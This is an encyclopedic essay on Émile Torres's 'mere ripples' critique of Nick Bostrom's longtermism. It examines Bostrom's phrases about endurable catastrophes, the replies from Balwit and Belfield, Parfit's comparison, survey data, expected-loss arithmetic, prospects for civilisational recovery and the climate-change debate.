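# The "mere ripples" critique: Torres, Bostrom and the weight of catastrophes that humanity survives

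## Bostrom's two passages and Torres's three charges

The "mere ripples" critique is an objection to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It takes its name from a phrase by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that even the worst catastrophes people have lived through, including world wars and great epidemics, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) described a recoverable breakdown of global civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian who had earlier defended the study of existential risks, began arguing in 2021 that both statements follow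 from longtermism. Torres sees in them a way of thinking that makes light of mass death and might one day help to cause it.

### Which disasters count as existential

Both lines rest on a distinction, drawn in the 2002 paper, between disasters that humanity can get over and disasters that it cannot. Bostrom sorted risks along two axes. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population, or the whole of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the members of that group fare. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. A terminal risk annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Terminal therefore covers more than death, and for a single person Bostrom's examples include severe permanent brain injury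 and a lifetime in prison. The two axes give six cells, and he put an example in five of them:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |

The cell marked X contains risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". If such an outcome occurs, it is an existential catastrophe. A disaster from which humanity could eventually recover is a non-existential catastrophe, however large.

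Bostrom classes genocide as terminal for the people it destroys but not existential, because humankind survives it. He says the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which could be terminal for the cities it hit. He puts moderate global warming, a major world recession and a worldwide but temporary "dark age" in the global endurable cell. He adds that calling a risk endurable does not mean that it is acceptable or that it isn't very serious. This caveat is important to his defenders.

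Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension, by which he means the best estimate available at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some people feared beforehand that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not have.

Under the second half of the definition, about curtailed potential, an existential catastrophe can happen while human beings go on living. One of Bostrom's four classes, the "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", his word for what humans might become through radical technological enhancement. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, calls this outrageous. The definition puts a nuclear war that starves nine billion people in the same category as 800 million years of good lives at roughly today's level of technology.

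Later writers have loosened the definition. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, points to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's potential but leaves open what that potential is for. He proposes that humanity decide this in a "Long Reflection". Belfield says that if people then chose to stay on Earth and remain human, longtermists would not have to count the choice as a catastrophe.

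### Longtermism and its arithmetic

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, by Avital Balwit, bases longtermism on three ideas: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can affect how well their lives go. Strong longtermism, which the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend, goes further, holding that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices. Much of the support for both versions comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good.

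Longtermists often compare a small chance of a very good result with a certainty of a modest one. They usually do this by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives is worth the same as saving ten for certain.

That calculation requires an account of what is valuable. Total utilitarianism is a simple one, on which we should maximise the sum of everybody's wellbeing. Adding a happy life raises that sum, just as improving an existing life does, so a happy person who never comes into existence counts as a loss.

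If humanity lasts, the sum could become enormous, which is why longtermists speak of astronomical stakes. Belfield notes that trillions of people could live even if nobody ever left Earth. If humanity spread through space and ran conscious minds on computers, one of Bostrom's later estimates reaches 10⁵⁸ lives. Compared with a future that large, a disaster that leaves the future intact looks small, however badly it harms the people caught in it.

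Writers disagree about how far longtermism needs total utilitarianism. Belfield thinks longtermism does not need it, and credits Ord with showing longtermism's affinity with conservatism, virtue ethics and the idea of obligations to the past. Torres treats total utilitarianism as integral to the longtermism that derives from Bostrom.

### The texts in order

Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He circulated a complete draft of *The Future of Humanity* in 2007 and published it in a philosophy collection in 2009. In 2013 he restated the case, adding some of its largest numbers, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

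Torres then broadly supported the field, and in 2017 published a book in favour of it, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, under the name Phil Torres, which they also used throughout the exchange that followed. They broke with the field in a self-published mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, which they announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, replied there on 8 March 2021. He agreed that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer versions of longtermism avoid them.

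Torres took the argument to a wider public in two magazine essays in 2021. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* appeared in July in Current Affairs, an American political magazine. *Against longtermism* followed in October in the online magazine Aeon. In it, Torres wrote as "a former longtermist" and called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

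Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied to both essays. She said that Torres had quoted selectively and missed how much longtermists differ among themselves. Torres responded with *A Harmful Idea*, which reprints the first half of her reply with comments between the paragraphs.

### Three charges

Torres tends to combine several accusations, sometimes in a single sentence. The three-part division below is not Torres's own, but it helps because the accusations concern different things, and a reply that refutes one may not refute the others.

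One of Torres's charges, made in Current Affairs, is that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities like WWII (and the Holocaust)" by judging everything against a cosmic future. The main evidence is Bostrom's "mere ripples" line, which Torres paraphrases in the Aeon essay as turning history's worst disasters into "almost imperceptible trivialities". Torres objects to the comparison itself, because it makes every recorded death toll seem negligible beside the number of people who might live in the future.

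Torres's charge of neglect concerns future disasters. In the Aeon essay, Torres argues that if the Holocaust and AIDS were ripples, then future disasters of the same scope and intensity must be ripples too, and "we ought not to worry much about them" unless they threaten humanity's survival or potential. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres describes the result as a "moral excuse". Torres's main example is climate change, and another is global poverty.

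Torres also applies the charge to philanthropy. Torres quotes Bostrom's warning against using scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and takes it to cover nearly all giving that does not reduce existential risk. Torres thinks this view appeals to the very rich because it excuses them from worrying about poverty or global warming and lets them feel they are better people for attending to something grander.

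Torres objects that the longtermist framework gives climate change a low priority, whatever its adherents feel. Torres does not accuse longtermists of indifference to these problems. When Balwit answered that longtermists do care about climate change, Torres denied having claimed otherwise.

The most serious charge is that longtermism could be used to justify new atrocities. In the forum discussion, readers of the mini-book quoted its thesis that longtermism has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe" and could prove disastrous if powerful politicians or even lone actors took its central claims seriously. This is an old worry about ends and means. If the end is worth astronomically more than anything now at stake, the calculation seems to permit almost any means of reaching it.

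Torres borrows an illustration from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument destroys Germany with nuclear weapons to avert a small risk of extinction. Torres also cites Bostrom's willingness to keep pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. But the Current Affairs essay acknowledges that some longtermists had begun to propose limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future.

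This last charge is conditional, since it concerns what a believer might do under pressure. In Inverse's interview *The Future of Earth*, Torres imagines somebody convinced that an existential catastrophe is imminent and that they must stop it at all costs: "Maybe that means violence. Maybe that even means genocide".

All three charges have the same target, which Torres named "Bostromism" in the forum discussion of the mini-book. Torres used the term for the web of moral claims in Bostrom's writings, and said its two main ingredients were total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings by technology. *A Harmful Idea* extends the target to recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Torres says there that the criticism is of the position Bostrom sets out, and that it does not much matter whether Bostrom personally is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by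 their results.

### The charge since 2021

Torres's later work makes much the same charges in a different setting. In a May 2023 conversation with Current Affairs editor Nathan J. Robinson, *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres distinguished "two related but distinct issues": longtermism may lead true believers to "minimize, trivialize, or ignore" contemporary problems, and it may justify extreme and possibly violent acts in their minds. The charges of neglect and licence remain, but Torres now applies the charge of trivialising to present suffering and no longer treats past atrocities separately.

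Torres also gave Robinson two reasons for rejecting the premises. The first is that we are clueless about what the world will look like in a thousand years, let alone a billion, which is a reason to work on problems we understand. The second is that the claim that it would be a catastrophe if future people were never born rests on a theory of value that many philosophers dispute.

The same year, Torres published *Human Extinction*, a long history of ideas about the end of humanity. By the time Tribune published *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres's target had widened from longtermism to "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres regards these as one bundle of overlapping ideologies. The encyclopedia entry *Émile P. Torres* credits the term jointly to Torres and the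 computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In the 2025 journal article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres addresses the ethics of extinction directly and asks whether such an end would be so bad.

### What Torres accepts

Torres's slogan is to care about the long term "but don't be a longtermist". "You ought to care equally about people no matter when they exist", Torres writes in Current Affairs. Like longtermists, Torres argues that if distance in space is no reason to discount somebody's interests, neither is distance in time. Torres thinks present people should make sacrifices for those who will live with climate change hundreds or thousands of years from now.

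In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres accepts that if there are people in 5,000 years, they should not have to deal with our nuclear waste, but rejects the demand that vast numbers of people come to exist in the first place. Torres believes longtermists blur these two ideas.

Two invented cases show the difference. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If both acts lose the same amount of wellbeing, Torres argues, they are morally equivalent for someone who only adds up wellbeing. Torres thinks Joey has done something terrible to a million people, while Suzy has no victims, because the people whose births she prevents never exist.

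This is close to what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Torres says they know the problems such views face, but *A Harmful Idea* does not go into them. The paper also does not settle what to call the resulting position. At one point Torres calls themselves a "longtermist", provided the word does not mean Bostrom's kind, and later explains why they are not a longtermist.

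## The world wars and great epidemics as "mere ripples"

The phrase comes from a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on why people are badly prepared for existential risks. He argues that neither evolution nor culture has given us ways of managing them. He says our instincts come from long experience of other dangers, such as wild animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, Bhopal, earthquakes, droughts, the two world wars, and epidemics from smallpox to AIDS. Disasters of these kinds have struck many times, and people learned to cope by trial and error. In the sentence Torres objects to, Bostrom writes that "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human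 suffering or happiness" or determined our species' long-term fate.

A few paragraphs later Bostrom explains that this matters because the usual approach to danger, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, works only if somebody survives. With an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He adds that the institutions and moral norms that grew out of past disasters may not help either, and that our fear is probably poorly matched to the threat because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster.

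That argument depends only on the claim about fate. It would hold even if the Second World War had doubled all the suffering in history, provided that humanity survived. Bostrom's *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a two-page article for the World Economic Forum's annual publication, keeps the ripples metaphor and the claim about fate but omits the claim about total suffering and happiness. It also refers simply to "wars", where the earlier list named the two world wars. Other scholars of catastrophic risk have since borrowed the phrase to compare past tragedies with the dangers ahead, and Torres co-wrote a history of the field with the ripples in its title.

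Shortly before the ripples sentence, Bostrom wrote that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". His examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade". He called both "extremely horrible events" that humanity could endure but that might be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. Someone who thought Nazism a small matter would be unlikely to write this. But the caveat is in an earlier section of the paper, so a reader who sees only the ripples sentence will miss it.

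### Smaller, or small?

In Torres's account of longtermist reasoning in Current Affairs, the 40 million civilian deaths in the Second World War were awful, but it would take "trillions and trillions and trillions" of such wars to approach the loss of a future in which 10⁵⁸ simulated people might one day exist. Torres also uses a much lower estimate, 10¹⁸ future lives on Earth alone, and says that by the same reasoning the war's civilian dead are like a grain of sand beside Mount Everest. Torres thinks people who reason this way trivialise the war and the Holocaust.

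Torres mentions the Holocaust and gives figures for the number of future people, neither of which appears in Bostrom's 2002 passage. Bostrom does list the Second World War, and it is fair to include the Holocaust in that. Torres takes the figures from later papers.

Bostrom seems not to have answered the charge in print. Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* defends the newer versions of longtermism but does not address the phrase. The plainest reply came from a commenter called AlexHT, in the forum discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* AlexHT wrote that some things are bigger than others, and that the smaller ones can still be bad or important. Torres replied to a different part of the comment, about whether longtermists regard the present world as fallen.

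As a piece of logic the reply is sound, and an older comparison helps to show why. On the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three possible futures:

1. The world stays at peace.
2. A nuclear war wipes out 99% of humanity.
3. A nuclear war wipes out everyone (100%).

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population and a war that kills everyone, each worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

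Parfit thought that two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness, while others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would object to the loss of future science, art and moral progress. So the comparison does not depend on total utilitarianism.

Parfit claims that the second difference is far larger than the first, which does not limit how large the first can be. With today's population, the first difference would include some eight billion deaths, and nothing in Parfit's reasoning implies that these deaths matter less.

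### How people rank the three outcomes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of death unspecified, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

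The researchers split 1,251 British participants at random into five groups. Of the 257 who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those found extinction uniquely bad. The other groups saw altered versions:

- The victims were zebras.
- The catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.
- A reminder asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction.
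- Humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They ran only the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of the participants with the expected ranking in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

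| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every rise over the plain version was statistically significant except for sterilisation among the Americans and the utopian future among the committed group.

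Parfit guessed right about what people say when simply asked. Schubert and colleagues think that people by default attend to the immediate victims, and by that measure a catastrophe that kills 80% does most of the harm of one that kills everybody. But a short reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert (2019) wrote in a blog post, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that the judgement "wasn't particularly stable".

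There are reasons to be cautious about the shift. With the reminder, the researchers came close to telling participants which consideration should decide the matter. The utopian version stipulates a wonderful future, which longtermists have to argue for. In a preliminary survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Nobody in the experiments was asked whether an 80% catastrophe would be a small thing, so the experiments do not directly test the charge of trivialising. They do help explain why the phrase "mere ripples" causes such offence. If most people judge a disaster by its victims, judging it by something else will sound to them like denying that the victims matter.

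The original team ran the American and Oxford replications, and no outside group appears to have rerun the three-outcome comparison. The closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares one author with the original. It found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad.

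One of their results is relevant to AlexHT's reply. When 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Two-thirds of the same people had called extinction bad, and those who ranked it below homelessness presumably did not think the end of humanity was trivial.

### What "mere" adds

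Bostrom's wording may belittle these disasters even if the comparison itself need not. "Mere" can simply mean "no more than", and his opening clause does call the events tragic, but "mere ripples" also suggests that, from a distant enough viewpoint, there is little to be upset about. His argument about instincts would work just as well with a sentence such as "terrible as they were, these disasters left humanity's future open", and Parfit compared far worse disasters without any such word. Bostrom may have felt the difficulty by 2006, when he put "merely" in inverted commas to describe asteroids that might kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, though he used none for the ripples in the same article.

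The clause about tragedy is also a problem because it confines the tragedy to "the people immediately affected" and then turns to humankind as a whole, as if the Holocaust mattered little to anyone but its victims. At Nuremberg, the Allies charged Nazi leaders with crimes against humanity, a phrase that suggests such acts concern everyone.

Still, Torres relies too much on tone, since a longtermist can hold the same position without using the word "mere". The remaining objection is to the measure. Bostrom lists earthquakes beside world wars because he considers only how much harm an event did and whether humanity recovered. Whether some people set out to murder others makes no difference to the total. Someone who thinks the intent to murder is the main thing to understand about the Holocaust will find the comparison irrelevant, however politely a longtermist phrases it. AlexHT assumes that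 we should compare catastrophes by size, so the reply doesn't answer this objection. The objection isn't specific to longtermism, though, since it applies to any ethics based only on adding up wellbeing.

### The choice of denominator

Did the worst disasters really leave the total of human suffering and happiness more or less where it was? The 40 million deaths that Torres cites are civilians only. Common estimates of all deaths in the Second World War run from about 70 to 85 million, and demographers' rough figure for everyone who has ever lived is 117 billion. What share the war dead make up depends on whom one divides by:

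| Compared with | Rough number of people | Share who died in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive around 1940 | 2.3 billion | 3 to 4% |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 117 billion | 0.06 to 0.07% |
| The lower estimate of future lives that Torres uses | 10¹⁸ | Less than one ten-billionth |

Bostrom's tense ("haven't significantly affected") suggests that he meant human experience up to now, which corresponds to the middle row. On that reading he has a case. But 0.06 to 0.07% is roughly one in every 1,500 people who have ever lived, all of whom died in a single six-year war, and we can't decide by arithmetic whether that is "significant". The Black Death, also on his list, killed a larger share of the people alive at the time than the war did.

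Deaths are a crude measure of suffering. They leave out the wounded, the bereaved and the enslaved, which counts against Bostrom. In his favor, hunger and disease made so much of earlier life miserable that even a world war adds proportionately less to the total. Nobody has measured either quantity. The claim is defensible with one choice of denominator but could hardly be proved with any, so the 2006 article was easier to defend without it. The natural way to judge how badly a disaster struck the world it happened in is to compare it with the population alive at the time.

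### The war and humanity's fate

Bostrom's own text gives reason to doubt the claim about fate, because one of the wars he calls ripples produced the first weapon with which, on his account, humanity might have ended its own history. Two paragraphs after the ripples passage, he dates the first man-made existential risk to the first detonation of an atomic bomb, which the United States built in the Manhattan Project, a crash programme of the Second World War. He adds that a "much greater existential risk" emerged when the United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals.

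A defender can point to the word "determined" and argue that the war changed the odds without settling the outcome, and that physicists might well have built the bomb a few years later in peacetime. Both points are fair, but Bostrom's claim is still weaker than it first appears, because a disaster that humanity survives can make it less likely to survive a later one.

Whether the war counts as a ripple also depends on who won. A Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade is endurable by Bostrom's definition. In the 2006 article, however, Bostrom lists as a possible existential catastrophe a totalitarian world government that oppresses its citizens, bans human enhancement and uses surveillance and mind control to rule out rebellion. The two regimes differ largely in how far they reach and how long they last, and nobody in 1941 could be sure of either. Bostrom holds that a risk depends on the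 best estimate available at the time. By that rule, the war may have carried some existential risk while people were fighting it, and it looks like a ripple only in hindsight.

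## The collapse of civilisation as "a small misstep for mankind"

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom discusses disasters far larger than the ones he had called ripples. He gives two examples that would wreck the world without ending the species: an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and a pandemic that kills everyone it infects, perhaps 95% of the world's population, while a few groups quarantine themselves in time. He writes that extinction and other existential catastrophes are different because "a comeback is impossible". He considers a breakdown of global civilisation a potentially recoverable setback "from the perspective of humanity as a whole". Adapting Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, he calls it "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

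In the next sentence, Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe is therefore "qualitatively distinct" from a "mere" collapse (the quotation marks around "mere" are his). But he adds that, as far as our moral and prudential attitudes go, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In an endnote to that sentence, he asks how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that "merely killed 99% of all humans" and allowed for recovery. He doesn't answer, because doing so "requires a theory of value", and refers readers to two of his own papers and to Parfit.

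### The missing sentence

Torres quoted the "small misstep" line in 2021 without the sentence that follows it. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit gives this as an example of selective quotation. She thinks the missing sentence shows that longtermists still give a collapse of civilisation its full importance and consider an existential catastrophe even more important. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that the phrase "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thought as a whole, while concepts such as existential risk and "maxipok" have a large role.

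Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (MacAskill and Assadi, *Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026). A nuclear war that killed billions would count as an OK outcome if the survivors could rebuild.

Balwit is right about the omission. Anyone who read the line only in Torres's essays would think that Bostrom had joked about billions of deaths and moved on. But Torres is right that Bostrom draws no conclusion from the missing sentence. Bostrom's remark slightly later that a collapse could be "a significant feature in the larger picture for humanity" if it formed part of a repeating pattern is better evidence for Torres than the joke, because it suggests that a single collapse might not be significant.

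The full passage shows that Bostrom does not consider mass death a small matter, but he still ranks a collapse far below extinction. That ranking depends on the collapse being "recoverable".

### What the ranking assumes

Bostrom accepts that a collapse would be an existential disaster if nobody could ever rebuild, but he finds it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that humans survive and that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. He notes that every collapse in history has been local, with other advanced societies left to carry on. We can infer little from these cases about a global collapse, which has no precedent. Requiring that rebuilding be permanently impossible is also a demanding test, because survivors might be able to rebuild but be wiped out by another disaster before they do.

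A short formula makes the assumption easier to see:

**Expected loss = N + F[p + (1 − p)d]**

Here N is the number of people the catastrophe kills, and F is the number who would otherwise have lived in the future. With probability p, civilisation never recovers and all of F is lost. With probability 1 − p, it recovers, but the future still loses a share d of its value, perhaps because the new civilisation is crueller or less free. The formula gives present and future lives equal weight, which Torres rejects, so this is a test of Bostrom's ranking on longtermist terms.

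At today's population, Bostrom's pandemic would kill about 7.6 billion people. The table sets F at 10¹⁴, a low figure by longtermist standards, which Greaves and MacAskill use in their case for strong longtermism.

| Chance of no recovery (p) | Value lost despite recovery (d) | Expected loss of future lives | Compared with the deaths | Total loss as a share of extinction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
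| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.008% |
| 1% | 0 | 10¹² | 130 times | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 6 × 10¹² | 780 times | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2,500 times | 19% |

The collapse looks like a small misstep only in the top row. Once p passes about 1 in 13,000, the expected loss of future lives exceeds the 7.6 billion deaths, and a larger F would lower that threshold. The astronomical numbers that Torres blames for making a collapse look trivial have that effect only if recovery is almost certain and almost complete. If there is any real doubt about that, they make preventing a collapse extremely important.

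This should not comfort longtermists too much, because the 7.6 billion dead account for less than 1% of the total loss in the second row. Someone who reasons this way has a very strong motive to prevent the catastrophe, but very little of that motive is concern for the people it would kill.

### Would civilisation recover?

Some longtermists have treated p and d as negligible. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, associates that view with the Future of Humanity Institute, among others. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who contrasted a full existential catastrophe with "a merely billions dead catastrophe". Beckstead, who was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving), shared the longtermist premise that the far future matters overwhelmingly,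 but thought it gave no clear reason to concentrate on extinction.

He compared events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. For every risk he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, he thought the smaller event was much more likely. He also thought civilisation might not fully recover from it, though he called the chance of this highly uncertain. He therefore guessed that survivable catastrophes threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does. For example, if a collapse is twenty times likelier than extinction and would reduce the expected value of the future by 5%, the two risks are equally serious.

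Beckstead's main reason for doubting recovery is that nobody really knows why science, technology and social conditions have improved so fast in the last few centuries. David Christian, a historian, told him that some form of industrialisation was more or less inevitable once a species could pass enough knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, thought it had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe could permanently destroy that kind of culture. Past disasters are a poor guide to whether we would recover. Beckstead cites estimates that the Black Death killed 17% to 45% of the world's population, but it happened before the rapid progress began. The other disasters on his list killed around 5% at most.

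Luisa Rodriguez addressed a narrower question in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). She judged extinction within about a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" after a catastrophe that killed 50% of humanity, "very unlikely" after one that killed 90%, and "fairly unlikely" after one that killed 99.99%. The last two cases also included damaged infrastructure and a colder climate. Survivors could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm and fish. They would also be scattered, so the same drought or epidemic would probably not reach them all. If there were 800 separate groups of 10,000 people, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is only about 1 in 3,000. That assumes the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez points out that any correlation would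 raise the figure.

She thinks extinction would become more likely than survival only if the population fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people. The pandemic Bostrom describes would leave about 400 million.

This is good evidence that a collapse would not quickly lead to extinction, but p also covers survivors who never rebuild, and Rodriguez set aside both indefinite stagnation and permanent dystopia. She openly acknowledges that the work is preliminary. She spent five to ten hours studying how people would manage without modern food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on recovery from collapse than anyone else, so this important premise has little research behind it.

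Ord, in *The Precipice*, also thinks an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, even after a nuclear winter, because New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would escape the worst of it. The forum post *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* disputes this. MacAskill expects recovery even if 99% of people die, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he worries that survivors might lack the coal they would probably need to industrialise again, because people are using up the deposits that are easiest to reach. If he is right, burning coal now makes a later collapse harder to recover from, apart from its effect on the climate.

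### A worse recovery

Even a civilisation that recovers could do much worse than the one it replaced. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Belfield thinks extinction or permanent ruin after a collapse is unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that he expected a culture formed after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded than today's.

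There are reasons to doubt this. Democracy seems to have arisen independently several times, and some of the countries best placed to survive a nuclear winter are democracies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise* (2013) raises the possibility that a humane, fairly peaceful culture would emerge again as civilisation matured. In principle, d could be negative if the survivors built something better, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

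Bostrom comes close to assuming that d is zero when he defends maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi quote his suggestion that many good enough civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". They see no reason to expect this. A permanent dictator, for instance, might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. In one of their examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% worse at every later time. Under maxipok, humanity should choose the world government, even though it can expect 95% of the original value with the government and 99% without it.

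This is an important concession from a leading defender of strong longtermism. It means events short of existential catastrophe can matter enormously even to someone who cares only about the far future. But *Beyond Existential Risk* is mostly about who controls advanced AI and which values and institutions become permanent. A flood or famine that has no lasting effect on civilisation would still rank very low.

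### Climate change

Torres opens the Current Affairs essay with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. In late 2020 Tallinn told CNBC that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk" unless there is a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself, as probably happened on Venus. Torres traces this opinion to Bostrom, who had classified "moderate" warming as endurable.

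Bostrom gives a longer version of his view in the 2009 paper. He cites the Stern Review, a British government report, which estimated the cost of unchecked warming as equivalent to a permanent 5% to 20% cut in consumption per person. He calls this "a huge harm" in absolute terms. But output per person grew by some 860% in the twentieth century, so he expects other influences on growth to outweigh the economic effects of warming. The arithmetic is right as far as it goes, since a world that became 9.6 times richer and then lost a fifth of its income would still be 7.7 times richer than at the start. But an average doesn't show how unevenly the losses would fall. Torres points to the people of the Maldives, who stand to lose their country, and to the 18 million Bangladeshis whom rising seas and other effects of warming may displace by 2050.

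Torres also says that, on this view, warming without a runaway scenario would be a "small misstep for mankind". Bostrom used that phrase in a different part of the paper, about nuclear war and a pandemic, not the climate.

Balwit separates three questions that she thinks Torres conflates: whether longtermists care about climate change, whether it in fact raises the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and whether, given those answers, the term "existential risk" should apply to it. She says that longtermists do care, that they disagree about the facts, and that those who think neither outcome likely have good reason to avoid the term. She adds that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not mean that you are fine with murder.

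The distinctions are useful, but they do not answer Torres's main objection. Torres tentatively agrees that warming is unlikely to stop humanity from eventually colonising space, but objects that longtermists make existential risk the top priority and then define it in a way that leaves out most climate suffering.

The factual question matters more than this exchange suggests. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a 1-in-1,000 chance means an expected loss of 10¹¹ lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive. So on Ord's figures climate change is an existential risk and an enormous problem, and it looks minor only in comparison with AI, where the risk is a hundred times greater.

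Climate change can also make other dangers worse. Ord calls anything that raises the chance of something else destroying humanity's future an existential risk factor. His main example is war between great powers, which he thinks adds more than a percentage point to the total risk this century. If warming made such a war more likely, an estimate of warming's direct effects would understate the danger. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the field for "simplistic, threat-based models" and say that disaster research and climate science have better methods.

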